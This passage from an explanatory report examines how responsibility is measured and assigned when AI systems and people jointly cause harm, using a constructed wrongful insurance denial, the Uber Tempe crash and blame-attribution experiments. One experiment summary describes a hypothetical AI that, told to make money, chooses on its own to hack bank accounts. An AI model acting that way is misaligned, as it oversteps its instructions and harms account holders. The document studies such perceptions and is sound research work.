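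These averages are a reason for an investigator not to assume that adding a reviewer made a system safer, or that adding a model helped the reviewers. They combine speed, accuracy and quality across very different tasks, so the investigator cannot use them in place of a claims department's missing numbers.

### But-for causes and degrees of responsibility

Counting errors shows how often each kind occurs. Several formal measures are instead meant to quantify how much each party contributed to a single result. They are easiest to compare on a simplified version of the denied claim, in which the model wrongly recommended denial and the nurse approved the recommendation without checking it. In this version, the insurer would have paid if either the model had made the right recommendation or the nurse had checked it.

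The simple counterfactual (but-for) test from the first section identifies both failures as causes. Under a different procedure, the model and the nurse assess the claim separately, and the insurer pays only if both favour payment. If both miss the letter, either failure alone is enough for a denial, so the test identifies neither as a cause.

In 2004, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility that handles both situations. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, give the formula as

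1/(*N* + 1)

where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before this party's conduct made the difference. When both failures were needed, each already made the difference, so *N* is 0 and each party's degree is 1. When either failure was enough, the other party's would have to go first, so *N* is 1 and each degree is 1/2.

The degrees add up to 2 in the original case, so they are not shares of a whole. A degree of 1 means that a party could have prevented the harm by acting differently while everything else stayed the same. The measure also requires knowing what would have happened after each change. This is uncertain for the denied claim, because a nurse who had checked might still have misread the letter.

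### Shapley shares

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, does produce shares. Investigators imagine the failures occurring one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much each one raises the chance of harm when it arrives. For party *i* among *n* parties, the share is

Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)!/*n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every group *S* of the other parties, |*S*| is the size of the group, and *v*(*S*) is the chance of harm when only the members of *S* fail. If both failures were needed, whichever comes first adds nothing and the second adds everything, so each gets 1/2. If either was enough, the first adds everything and the second nothing, and each again gets 1/2.

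| Measure | Both failures were needed | Either failure was enough |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Both are causes | Neither is a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Shapley share | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

The Shapley value is more informative when failures only raise the chance of harm. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use the example of two self-driving cars that approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. The first car would have failed to stop 20% of the time if it had braked, and the second 60%. If both had braked, they would still have crashed 12% of the time, so braking would have reduced the risk by 88 percentage points. The Shapley value assigns 64 of those points to the first car and 24 to the second, because the first could have stopped more reliably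 and so bears more of the responsibility for not braking.

The same method can combine the earlier tests of the denied claim. The model recommended denial in 97% of replays without the letter and 4% with it. Nurses under the quota missed 69% of seeded wrong denials. Suppose they would miss only 10% under a quota of 120 claims. Multiplying the model's denial rate by the nurses' miss rate gives the chance of a wrong denial for each combination of letter and quota.

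| | Hurried review | Unhurried review |
|---|---|---|
| Letter missing | 66.9% | 9.7% |
| Letter present | 2.8% | 0.4% |

The two faults together raise the chance of a wrong denial from 0.4% to 66.9%, an increase of 66.5 points. The missing letter's Shapley share of that increase is 36.7 points (55%), and the hurried review's is 29.8 points (45%).

That split looks more precise than it is. The missing letter alone adds 9.3 points and the hurry alone adds 2.4. The other 54.9 appear only when both faults are present, and the Shapley value divides them equally between the two. Equal division is a reasonable convention for splitting a bill, but no experiment could show whether it is right. An investigator would tell readers more by reporting the four percentages in the table, which show that repairing either fault prevents most of these denials.

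The shares also depend on how investigators list the parties. If the hurried review required both the managers' quota and the nurse's choice to skip this file, there are three necessary failures instead of two. In the simple version of the case, the software's share would then fall from a half to a third, the same as each of the others, although nothing about the software had changed. Qi and colleagues raise a different objection, that Shapley shares tend to put more blame on whoever contributes more to the task.

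### Measuring the human share of the information

Douer and Meyer's own measure ignores right and wrong answers. It asks how unpredictable the final decision remains once the recommendation is known, and attributes what is left to the person:

*H*(*Z* | *Y*)/*H*(*Z*)

*Z* is the final decision and *Y* the recommendation. *H*(*Z*) is the entropy of the decision, a measure of uncertainty, and *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the entropy that remains for someone who knows the recommendation. A score of 0 means the recommendation fully determines the decision, and 1 means the two are independent.

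On the 1,000 constructed claims, the nurses made 40 overrides. Suppose the model recommended payment on half the claims and denial on half, and that the nurses overrode 20 of each. The entropy of the final decision is then 1 bit. What remains once the recommendation is known is

−0.04 log₂ 0.04 − 0.96 log₂ 0.96 = 0.24 bits

so the human share is 24%. It would also be 24% if all 40 overrides had been mistakes. And a nurse who read every file with care and agreed with the model each time would score 0, the same as one who read nothing.

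The measure is more useful for designing a system than for investigating a harm. Douer and Meyer applied it to a simulated weapon system in which a person had the final say over each target. They assumed a perfectly rational operator, and the human share still fell below 20% once the machine was more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects. A designer who gets such a result should not count on the operator as a safeguard.

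The measure is an average over many decisions, so it cannot be computed for a single event. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore adds two measures for single cases. One compares the probability a person should reach using all the available information with the probabilities based on the system's information alone and on the person's own information alone. In the paper's example, the chance of a real signal is 72% based on an alarm and 1% based on the operator's observations. Combining the two properly gives 8%, which is much closer to the operator's figure, so Douer and Meyer assign the operator 79% of the contribution to the information.

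The second measure rates how reasonable the person's action was by comparing its expected value with that of the best action available, given what the person knew. The operator in the example ignored the alarm, and the signal turned out to be real. The decision still gets the full score of 1, because ignoring the alarm had the higher expected value at 8%. Separating the quality of a decision from its result is a strength, since people who know that a patient was harmed tend to judge the reviewer by the harm.

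Both measures fit the denied claim badly. If the claim summary added nothing to the recommendation, the nurse supplied none of the information, and the first measure gives a human share of 0. The second measure is based only on the information the nurse had, so it can rate the approval as reasonable even if the nurse should have opened the documents tab. Its scores also depend on the units used to value actions. An action worth 0.25 less than the best one scores 78%, but if the same values are expressed in units a tenth of the size, the gap becomes 2.5 and the score drops to 8%.

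### Assigning responsibility by rule

Qi and colleagues, whose X-ray experiment was described earlier, offer a procedure for counting errors and assigning responsibility for them. They call an error avoidable if a person working alone would not have made it, and inevitable otherwise. They divide the inevitable errors by whether the AI system flagged the case for a person to decide.

| Type of error | Number in the X-ray experiment | Whom the rules hold responsible |
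|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | 73 | The AI system and the designers of the flagging mechanism |
| Inevitable, not flagged | 83 | The AI system and the designers of the flagging mechanism |
| Inevitable, flagged | 2 | The person who decided |

The counts are results of the simulation, but Qi and colleagues stipulate the last column. By their own definition, flagging the 83 cases would have changed nothing. They still assign those errors to the system and its designers, reasoning that a responsible AI system should always consider asking for help. That may be a good standard for designers, but it concerns duty, and readers could easily mistake "156 of 158" for a finding about cause.

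The simulated doctor never tires, has no quota, and cannot be influenced by the model's output. With only two errors in flagged cases, the experiment provides almost no evidence about how people perform when the system refers cases to them.

The 1,000 claims are a harder test of the rules. All of them go to a nurse, so all count as flagged. Under the earlier assumptions, the nurses would have made the 20 shared errors and the 15 wrong overrides without the model. Those 35 errors are inevitable and flagged, so under the rules the nurses are responsible for all of them, including the 20 where the model was also wrong. The 35 interaction errors are avoidable, so responsibility goes to the AI system and the designers of the flagging mechanism, on the grounds that these errors would not have happened if the system had referred the decision to a person. But the system did refer these claims to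 a nurse, and its recommendation misled the nurse. The framework has no category for such errors, and someone who followed it would try to improve the flagging when the fault lay in how the recommendation affected the nurse.

Qi and colleagues also measure how much using AI worsens results overall by comparing the joint system with a person working alone. The comparison is fair in the X-ray experiment, where the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one measure of accuracy, fell from 0.896 to 0.831. It is less convincing in their second case study, in which GPT-4 replaced one of two essay graders. The joint grades' agreement with the reference grades was 0.478, where 1 is perfect, and Qi and colleagues report the remaining 0.522 as the degree of blameworthiness. Two human graders would not have agreed perfectly with the reference grades either, so part of that 0.522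 is not due to the AI.

The distinction between avoidable and inevitable errors is worth keeping. An investigator can count errors of each kind, add interaction errors as a separate category, and assign responsibility later.

### When no one could have prevented the harm, or several people could

A different line of research examines decision procedures before anything goes wrong. In this work, a party is responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it could have prevented that outcome whatever the others did. A procedure has a responsibility gap if it can produce an outcome for which no single party is responsible in this sense. This is a narrower notion than the responsibility gap that philosophers discuss. A procedure has diffusion of responsibility if it can produce an outcome for which several parties are responsible.

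In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) studied procedures in which the parties act in turn and see each other's moves. They proved that two parties can avoid diffusion of responsibility only if one of them is a "dictator", able to secure any of the possible decisions whatever the other does. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), they studied yes-or-no decisions. They proved that if everyone can see what has happened so far, a procedure has no responsibility gap exactly when every path through it reaches a point at which someone is a dictator.

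A nurse who can approve or override any recommendation is a dictator in this sense. The claims department therefore has no responsibility gaps and no diffusion of responsibility, and the nurse alone is responsible for every wrong denial. The proofs are sound, but the conclusion shows how narrow the definition is. Like a signature, it identifies only who had the power to decide.

Adding a knowledge condition makes the definition more realistic. In one of Naumov and Tao's examples, Alice holds a long and a short straw and Bob draws one. Bob could have drawn the other, but he did not know which was which, so it seems wrong to hold him responsible for the result. Naumov and Tao therefore require that a party also know how to prevent the outcome. The nurse probably meets this condition too, because opening the documents tab and reading the letter would have revealed the right decision. If the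 letter had been missing from the tab as well, there would have been a responsibility gap.

The definition still applies to only one decision at a time. If the test covers only the denied claim, the nurse counts as able to prevent the denial. The result would be the same for each of the day's other 399 claims, although the quota left no time to read them all.

Checking a large organisation's procedures for responsibility gaps and diffusion is difficult. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, studied procedures written as logical formulas, in which each party acts once in a fixed order. They showed that deciding whether such a procedure is free of gaps or of diffusion belongs to classes of problems with no known method that is fast in every case. For a department with three or four parties, someone can write out all the combinations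 of actions by hand.

Before an insurer adds a second reviewer, it is worth considering how the two opinions will be combined, because the rule affects who is responsible for a wrong decision. Jiang and Naumov give the example of American states where a prisoner escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor agree. Neither can grant clemency alone, so nobody is responsible, in the formal sense, for the execution of an innocent person. An insurer would create the same gap if it required both a nurse and a doctor to support payment whenever the model recommended denial. If it instead required both to agree to a denial, either could stop a wrong one, and each could blame the other if neither did.

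Diffusion of responsibility is much the less serious problem. Suppose each reviewer independently catches 31% of wrong denials, so a single reviewer lets 69% through. If both reviewers must agree to a denial, 48% get through. If both must agree to payment, 90% get through. Under the first rule, reviewers who can see each other's decisions will probably let more than 48% through, since the second may rely on the first.

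## Judging who deserves blame, and why it tends to fall on the nearest person

The measures in the previous section can show that a missing letter and a hurried review both helped to cause a wrong denial, but not whether anyone deserves blame for it. The nurse, the managers who set the quota and the supplier's engineers each have a possible excuse, and an inquiry has to decide which excuses are good.

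### Control and knowledge

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) traces two of the first section's conditions for blame, control over one's actions and knowledge of what one is doing, back to Aristotle. Ignorance excuses people only if it was reasonable. Not knowing about the hospital letter excuses the nurse only if a careful nurse would not have looked for it either.

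In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can undermine both conditions. Such a machine derives its behaviour from data, so nobody directly controls what it does in a new case, and its makers often cannot foresee what it will do. Since the machine cannot deserve blame either, a harm it causes may leave a responsibility gap, in which no one meets the usual conditions for blame. The supplier's engineers could argue that they had no way to predict claims model 4.2's recommendation for a file they had never seen.

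One reply is that blame has never required such exact foresight. *In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymous abstract for a 2026 conference, summarises an argument by Köhler and colleagues that the standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed responsibility gaps. A builder who leaves a hole in the pavement uncovered can be blamed without having foreseen who would fall into it. Likewise, the engineers only had to foresee that document-selection software will sometimes leave out a document that matters. Those who think the gaps are real answer that the behaviour of learning systems is unpredictable in principle, so blaming anyone for it is unfair unless people have suitably constrained the system.

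The negligence reply is the stronger one for the denied claim. If the retrieval software drops the letter every time, a test on ordinary patient files would probably have revealed the fault. A real gap in responsibility would remain only if no reasonable test or precaution could have caught the failure.

### Many hands, and tracking and tracing

A harm can also look like nobody's fault because many people each had a small part in it. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, discussed this "problem of many hands" in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability for software. The others were bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies owning software without being liable for it.

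In the claims department, one engineer might have limited retrieval to five documents while another tested it only on short files. A purchasing manager might have accepted the supplier's test results, and an operations manager might have set the quota on the assumption that the model was nearly always right. Each could reasonably say that somebody else should have caught the problem. This differs from a responsibility gap because several of these people may meet the conditions for blame. It is hard to find them and work out what each did wrong, but the commissioning records described earlier can help.

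The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define the kind of human control that would prevent gaps in responsibility. *In the loop, out of sync* summarises their 2018 proposal as two conditions that a system must meet. The tracking condition requires the system to respond reliably to the reasons that the relevant people would consider morally decisive. The tracing condition requires that its behaviour be traceable to at least one person who understands its capabilities, limitations and likely effects.

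In replays of the denied claim, the model made the right recommendation in 96 of 100 runs that included the letter, so it responded well to proof of medical necessity when it received any. The whole system did not, because the retrieval step removed the proof before it reached the model. Investigators who tested only the model would wrongly conclude that the system met the tracking condition.

Tracing depends on who knew that the software could omit documents. An engineer at the supplier may have known, but that would have done little to help patients if nobody at the insurer knew. If nobody at either company understood the limitation, the system fails the tracing condition. Someone can still be responsible in that case, because somebody decided to use the system on patients' claims without finding out how it could fail.

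### The moral crumple zone

Matthias worried that there would be nobody to blame, but in the accidents Elish (2019) examined in *Moral Crumple Zones*, the public quickly blamed someone, usually the operator closest to the controls. Elish named this pattern after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

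Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes could not replace it because maintenance staff had left valves closed two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from a tank that stayed full and concluded there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

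Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later wrote that it would have been a minor incident "except for human failures", but it also criticised the control room's design and the plant's management. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks and chosen not to shut down the reactor. They had also told workers to test the valves in a way that cut corners.

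The operators' mistake at Three Mile Island was almost unavoidable given what their instruments showed. The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board, are harder to judge. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots without some of the usual protections against dangerous manoeuvres. One pilot pulled the nose up, and the wings began to lose lift. Pilots learn early in their training to recover from such a stall by pointing the nose down, and the crew had enough height and time to do it.

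The aircraft's design made the mistake harder to recognise. When the nose rose too far, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it made the readings valid again and the warning came back. The two control sticks did not move together, so neither pilot could feel that one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. Airbus had begun to replace the type of tube that froze, but not yet on this aircraft. The French investigators discussed training and cockpit design as well as the crew's responses, while American headlines focused on the pilots.

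Elish argues that the rules for certifying autopilots encourage this focus. An autopilot counts as working properly if it hands over control under the specified conditions, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. If the handover goes badly, the software has still met its standard, so only the pilot appears to have failed. The claims model could pass a similar test if the insurer judged it only by the documents it received.

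Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and one newspaper blamed a "computer mistake" in its headline. Elish points out that the technicians could detect the malfunction only through patients' reports of pain. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already found fault with the manufacturer. A few selected cases cannot show how common moral crumple zones are, but this contrast suggests that the risk is highest just after a public disaster in which someone visibly did the wrong thing.

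### The Uber crash in Tempe

The 2018 crash from the first section is a good test of Elish's concept because both the car and its driver failed badly. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software detected. The car was travelling at about 44 mph at night when a woman pushing a bicycle crossed the road outside a crosswalk.

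| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What it predicted or did | The driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the path | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane | Looking down |
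| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the path; planned to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the path; began a one-second delay before any emergency response | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Gave up control | Began to steer, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking across the road. Uber's engineers had also made no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. This was a serious omission on city streets, and the company knew about such pedestrians because its driver training covered them.

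The braking rules made the error more dangerous. The engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had the software wait one second whenever an emergency called for hard braking. The driver was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave no warning that the wait had begun. When the second ended, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, and it was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact.

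Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

The driver had started streaming a television programme on her phone before the car reached a public road, and it was still playing when the car hit the woman. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and glanced at it 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its log showed no activity at that point. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to react in time.

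Uber's testing division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. It had originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. About five months before the crash, it gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, put two people in each car. Cameras in the cars filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In those they did watch between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked this driver's recordings before the crash, although she had completed the same route 73 times.

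The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against automation complacency (the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that seldom fails). The NTSB also cited the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle tests. The NTSB does not assign blame, though a reader could take this order as a ranking of it. The law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

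Prosecutors charged only the driver. In March 2019, the county attorney of neighbouring Yavapai County, who reviewed the case because of a conflict of interest in Maricopa County, found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In November, Maricopa's prosecutors had still not decided whether to charge the driver, according to Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019). A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

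This outcome fits Elish's concept only partly. She defines a moral crumple zone by the operator's limited control, but this driver had enough control to prevent the death and knew that using her phone was forbidden. By the counterfactual test, several of Uber's decisions were probably causes too, including the decision to switch off Volvo's automatic emergency braking. The driver's guilt does not reduce the company's, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided. The best reading is that the driver deserved blame, and that the focus on her drew attention away from others who also deserved it.

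### Questions for an investigator

Elish offers the concept as a warning rather than a test, so investigators have to turn it into questions that evidence can answer. The table below applies five such questions to the Uber driver and to the nurse in the constructed claim.

| Question | The Uber driver | The nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Could this person have prevented the harm with the time and information available? | Yes, by watching the road | Yes, by opening one tab, though the quota left no time to read every file |
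| Should this person have known that the system could fail in this way? | Yes; training covered its limitations and pedestrians away from crosswalks | Not known until investigators see the training materials |
| Can people do this job reliably? | Doubtful; people are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails | No; the department caught 31% of seeded errors |
| Did this person do worse than most colleagues would have done? | Probably, though supervisors had caught 18 others using phones | Depends on colleagues' logs |
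| Who else knew of the danger and could have reduced it? | Uber's engineers and managers | Possibly whoever set the quota, designed the screen or limited the retrieval software |

The answers can point in different directions. An operator who was careless in a badly designed job may still deserve blame, but that does not excuse the design. Investigators should therefore answer the last question even when the other answers count against the operator, because they tend to stop looking once they have found one guilty person.

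The main objection to the concept of a moral crumple zone is that it can excuse real negligence. Almost every workplace has some flaw in its software, staffing or training, so almost anyone who makes a mistake could claim to be one. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, severely criticized Uber's safety management in a separate statement on the crash, but he also stressed that the driver knew the rule about phones. Elish herself accepts that the operators' actions led to the accident at Three Mile Island.

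The objection is a good reason to use the concept carefully, but not to drop it. Bad conditions reduce blame only to the extent that they make good conduct harder. Working alone on a familiar route made it harder for the Uber driver to stay alert, and the NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. This explains a wandering gaze well, but it is a weaker explanation for why she started a programme before the test began.

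The same reasoning applies to the nurse. The quota largely excuses the nurse's failure to read this file if the day's log shows that there was no time left, but excuses little if there were hours to spare. Either way, the managers may deserve blame for setting a quota that made careful review of every claim impossible.

### How people assign blame in experiments

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online studies, with 1,801 participants in total, that tested whether people blame the human in a joint decision. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake in processing loan applications, such as discriminating against applicants. Some read that a person worked with an AI system, and others that the person worked with a human colleague. Nothing in the story showed which team member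 was at fault. Participants then divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (all on the partner) to 100 (all on the person).

In every study, participants assigned more responsibility to a person whose partner was an AI system than to one whose partner was a colleague. In the first study, participants imagined themselves in the team and assigned themselves an average of 48 points of responsibility with an AI partner and 41 with a colleague. In the second, they judged somebody else, and the averages were about 65 and 51 for falsified financial records and 65 and 54 for a minor filing error, so the seriousness of the harm made little difference. The gaps in the last two studies were 9 to 10 points.

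Nyilasy and colleagues attribute much of the effect to perceived autonomy. In the second study, participants saw the AI system as less free to choose than a human colleague, and this perception statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which responsibility rose. They measured the perception but did not manipulate it, so the explanation is plausible but not established. In the fourth study, participants' views of the AI's mental abilities did not explain the effect.

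Participants in the first study still held the AI system slightly more responsible than themselves, taking 48 points and leaving it 52. Across these results, people assigned less responsibility to an AI partner than to a human one, and the difference went to the person working with it. The single scale forces this shift, because participants could not lower the AI's share without raising the person's, and they could not assign any responsibility to the bank or the supplier.

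In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100. In the case described in the first section, an AI system told a person to hack bank accounts. Other groups of participants read versions in which the roles were reversed or the hacker chose the method. The table gives the average blame in each version.

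| Version of the story | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person tells the AI to make money, and the AI chooses to hack accounts | 45 | 78 |
| A person tells the AI to hack accounts, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| The AI tells a person to make money, and the person chooses to hack accounts | 94 | 25 |
| The AI tells a person to hack accounts, and the person does | 87 | 57 |

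Participants readily blamed the AI system when it chose the harmful method by itself. When the AI system and a person both knowingly took part in the crime, participants blamed the person more, whether the person gave the order or carried it out. People apparently excuse an AI system, but not a person, for following an order, perhaps because they assume the person could refuse.

The list of parties also affected the ratings. When the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its instructions, blame for the person who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, although the person had done the same thing in both versions. Adding a developer who had skipped safety tests also lowered the person's ratings but hardly changed the AI's. An inquiry report that describes the software in detail and the staff in one line could therefore shift blame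 without any new evidence.

The two experiments in *In the loop, out of sync* come closest to a real workplace. Their 780 participants read about a hospital's AI system that wrongly gave a patient low priority, after which the patient died. The participants rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it. Ratings of the nurse were almost the same whether the nurse had to authorise each decision or only supervised and could step in. They changed greatly only when the nurse had no part in the decision once the system was running.

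The second experiment also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions. When it did not, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but they held the nurse just as responsible as when it did. This is the clearest experimental support for Elish's concern, since blaming others for the bad design did not reduce the blame on the frontline worker. The added blame was modest, however, with the design explaining only about 2% of the variation in the ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board.

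An earlier study by Lima and colleagues found less difference between people and machines. About 400 Americans read real bail cases from Florida in which either an AI program or a human judge had given advice or made the decision. They rated the AI and the judges about equally for blame, for causing the outcome and for a duty to compensate. They gave the judges more responsibility of other kinds, such as having the authority and skills for the task. Participants rated only the adviser or only the decision-maker, so the study does not show how they would have divided blame between an AI adviser and the judge who followed it.

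An AI system can also affect blame in malpractice cases by giving jurors something to compare the professional with. In a 2025 experiment in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. More of them found against the radiologist when an AI system had detected the abnormality than when the AI had also missed it. If the same holds for insurance, the nurse who approved the model's wrong denial would get less blame than one who had overridden a correct recommendation to pay, even if neither had opened the file.

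### Why the results conflict, and what a panel can do about it

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues compared blame for a person with an AI partner to blame for a person with a human partner. The hacking experiments compared blame for a person and an AI system in the same story, and the bail study compared blame for an AI system and a human in the same job. People can blame an AI system heavily and still blame its human partner more than they would if that person had worked with another human.

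The stories also gave participants different evidence. Participants in the hacking experiments knew who had chosen the crime, and they mostly blamed whoever that was. Participants in the loan studies knew only that the team had failed, so they had to assume who was in charge. Inquiry panels often know only this much at the start, which is when such assumptions can do the most damage. All of these participants judged short invented or summarised cases, whereas members of a real inquiry panel would have more time, more evidence and a chance to argue. Panel members may therefore be less biased, but nobody should assume they are unbiased.

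Before discussing blame, a panel can agree on what each party knew and what each could choose. It can then judge each party separately instead of dividing a fixed total of blame between them. These experiments did not test either precaution. The next section covers the separate question of how a court divides damages.

The loan studies also suggest a check. Panel members can imagine that the recommendation to deny came from a junior colleague who had seen the same five documents, and ask whether they would judge the nurse differently. Sometimes they should. For example, if the insurer had warned nurses that the software often misses documents, the nurse had more reason to check its work than a colleague's. But it would be a mistake to blame the nurse more just because software cannot deserve blame. If the recommendation was faulty, the panel should look instead at the people who built, bought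 and configured the system.

The panel should be equally careful if the nurse accepts all the blame. Participants in three of the four loan studies took more responsibility when their partner was an AI system, although nothing in the story suggested they had made the mistake. A nurse who says "I should have caught it" may be right, but the panel still has to find out whether the nurse had a fair chance to catch it.

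## Stating the finding and dividing liability

An inquiry's report has readers who never saw the evidence. Managers want to know what to repair, a disciplinary panel wants to know about the nurse's conduct, and a court may have to decide who pays. The report should answer each question separately.

### Writing the finding

Each statement in a finding needs a list of the records that support it, a degree of certainty, and a list of the missing evidence that could change it. For the denied claim, the statements about cause could look like this.

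| Statement | Records | How sure | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retrieval software left out the hospital letter | List of five retrieved documents; list of six in the file | Practically certain | Proof that the letter entered the file after retrieval |
| With the letter, the model would have recommended payment | 97 denials in 100 replays without the letter, 4 in 100 with it | Very likely | A difference between the restored system and the one in use that day |
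| The nurse approved the denial without opening the documents tab | Access log; 9 seconds on screen | Practically certain | Proof that a colleague was using the nurse's login |
| Reading the letter would have led the nurse to pay | The letter's contents | Probable | A trial in which other nurses read this file |
| The quota left too little time to read every file | 72 seconds per claim; four minutes for a proper review | Practically certain | New timings on ordinary files |
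| The quota kept the nurse from reading this file | None yet | Not established | The log of the nurse's whole day |
| The nurse would have paid the claim without the recommendation | Test on 1,000 claims | Leaning towards yes | A larger test on claims with a missing document |

Merging the two rows about the quota would be an easy mistake to make, because the first describes the department and the second describes one decision. A report that said only "the quota made proper review impossible" would excuse the nurse before anyone had collected the evidence to support that conclusion.

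The last row needs its number as well as its label. The chance is at least 64%, and the sampling range for that minimum is 48% to 76%. "Leaning towards yes" is about the strongest wording those figures support.

Most readers will want a summary, which could read as follows.

> The insurer wrongly denied this claim. Its retrieval software left out a hospital letter that proved the treatment necessary, and the model then recommended denial. A nurse approved the recommendation after 9 seconds without opening the documents tab, which held the letter. The quota allowed 72 seconds per claim, but a proper review takes about four minutes. The model would very likely have recommended payment if it had received the letter, and a nurse who read the letter would probably have paid. The inquiry has not established whether the quota kept this nurse from reading it.

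Blame belongs under a separate heading because it depends on different evidence. The managers deserve blame if they set the quota without timing a review, or timed one and ignored the result. The supplier's engineers deserve it if they never tested retrieval on ordinary patient files. The inquiry should not decide whether the nurse is to blame until it has seen the day's log and the training materials, and it should tell the nurse that this is still undecided.

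Investigators can supply the facts relevant to liability and leave the conclusion to lawyers. A court will want to know who employed the nurse, who operated the retrieval software and what the insurer had promised its patients. It will also want medical evidence, which none of the tests so far provides. Investigators can explain the denial completely without showing that it made the patient ill. If the disease would have progressed just as fast with treatment, the patient may still be owed the benefit but has no claim for the illness.

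### Why one percentage per party misleads

The Shapley calculation gave the missing letter 55% and the hurried review 45%. A manager who reads this will probably assume that fixing the review would prevent 45% of such errors. In the constructed figures, an unhurried review prevents 85% of them, and supplying the letter prevents 96%. These add up to far more than 100% because either repair stops most of the same errors.

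Other readers will take the 45% as the nurse's share of the blame, although the figure also covers the quota and doesn't depend on what the nurse knew. A lawyer may read it as a proposal for dividing damages. Because a single number can be read in all these ways, the report should give the effect of each repair and leave the percentages out of its statements about people.

Courts have to produce percentages because they must divide a sum of money. These percentages are judgements about fault, usually made by people who heard competing experts, and nobody should later cite them as measurements of cause.

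### How the law divides a loss

A negligence claim concerns conduct, so the patient could argue that the managers breached a duty of care by setting a quota that made it impossible to read the files, and that the nurse breached one by approving a file unread. Under vicarious liability, the insurer would normally pay for both. How responsibility is split between the nurse and the managers therefore hardly affects what the patient receives, though it matters a great deal for discipline and repair.

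A product liability claim is made against the supplier. The claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but in many legal systems does not have to show that the maker was careless. American courts have disagreed about whether software alone counts as a product.

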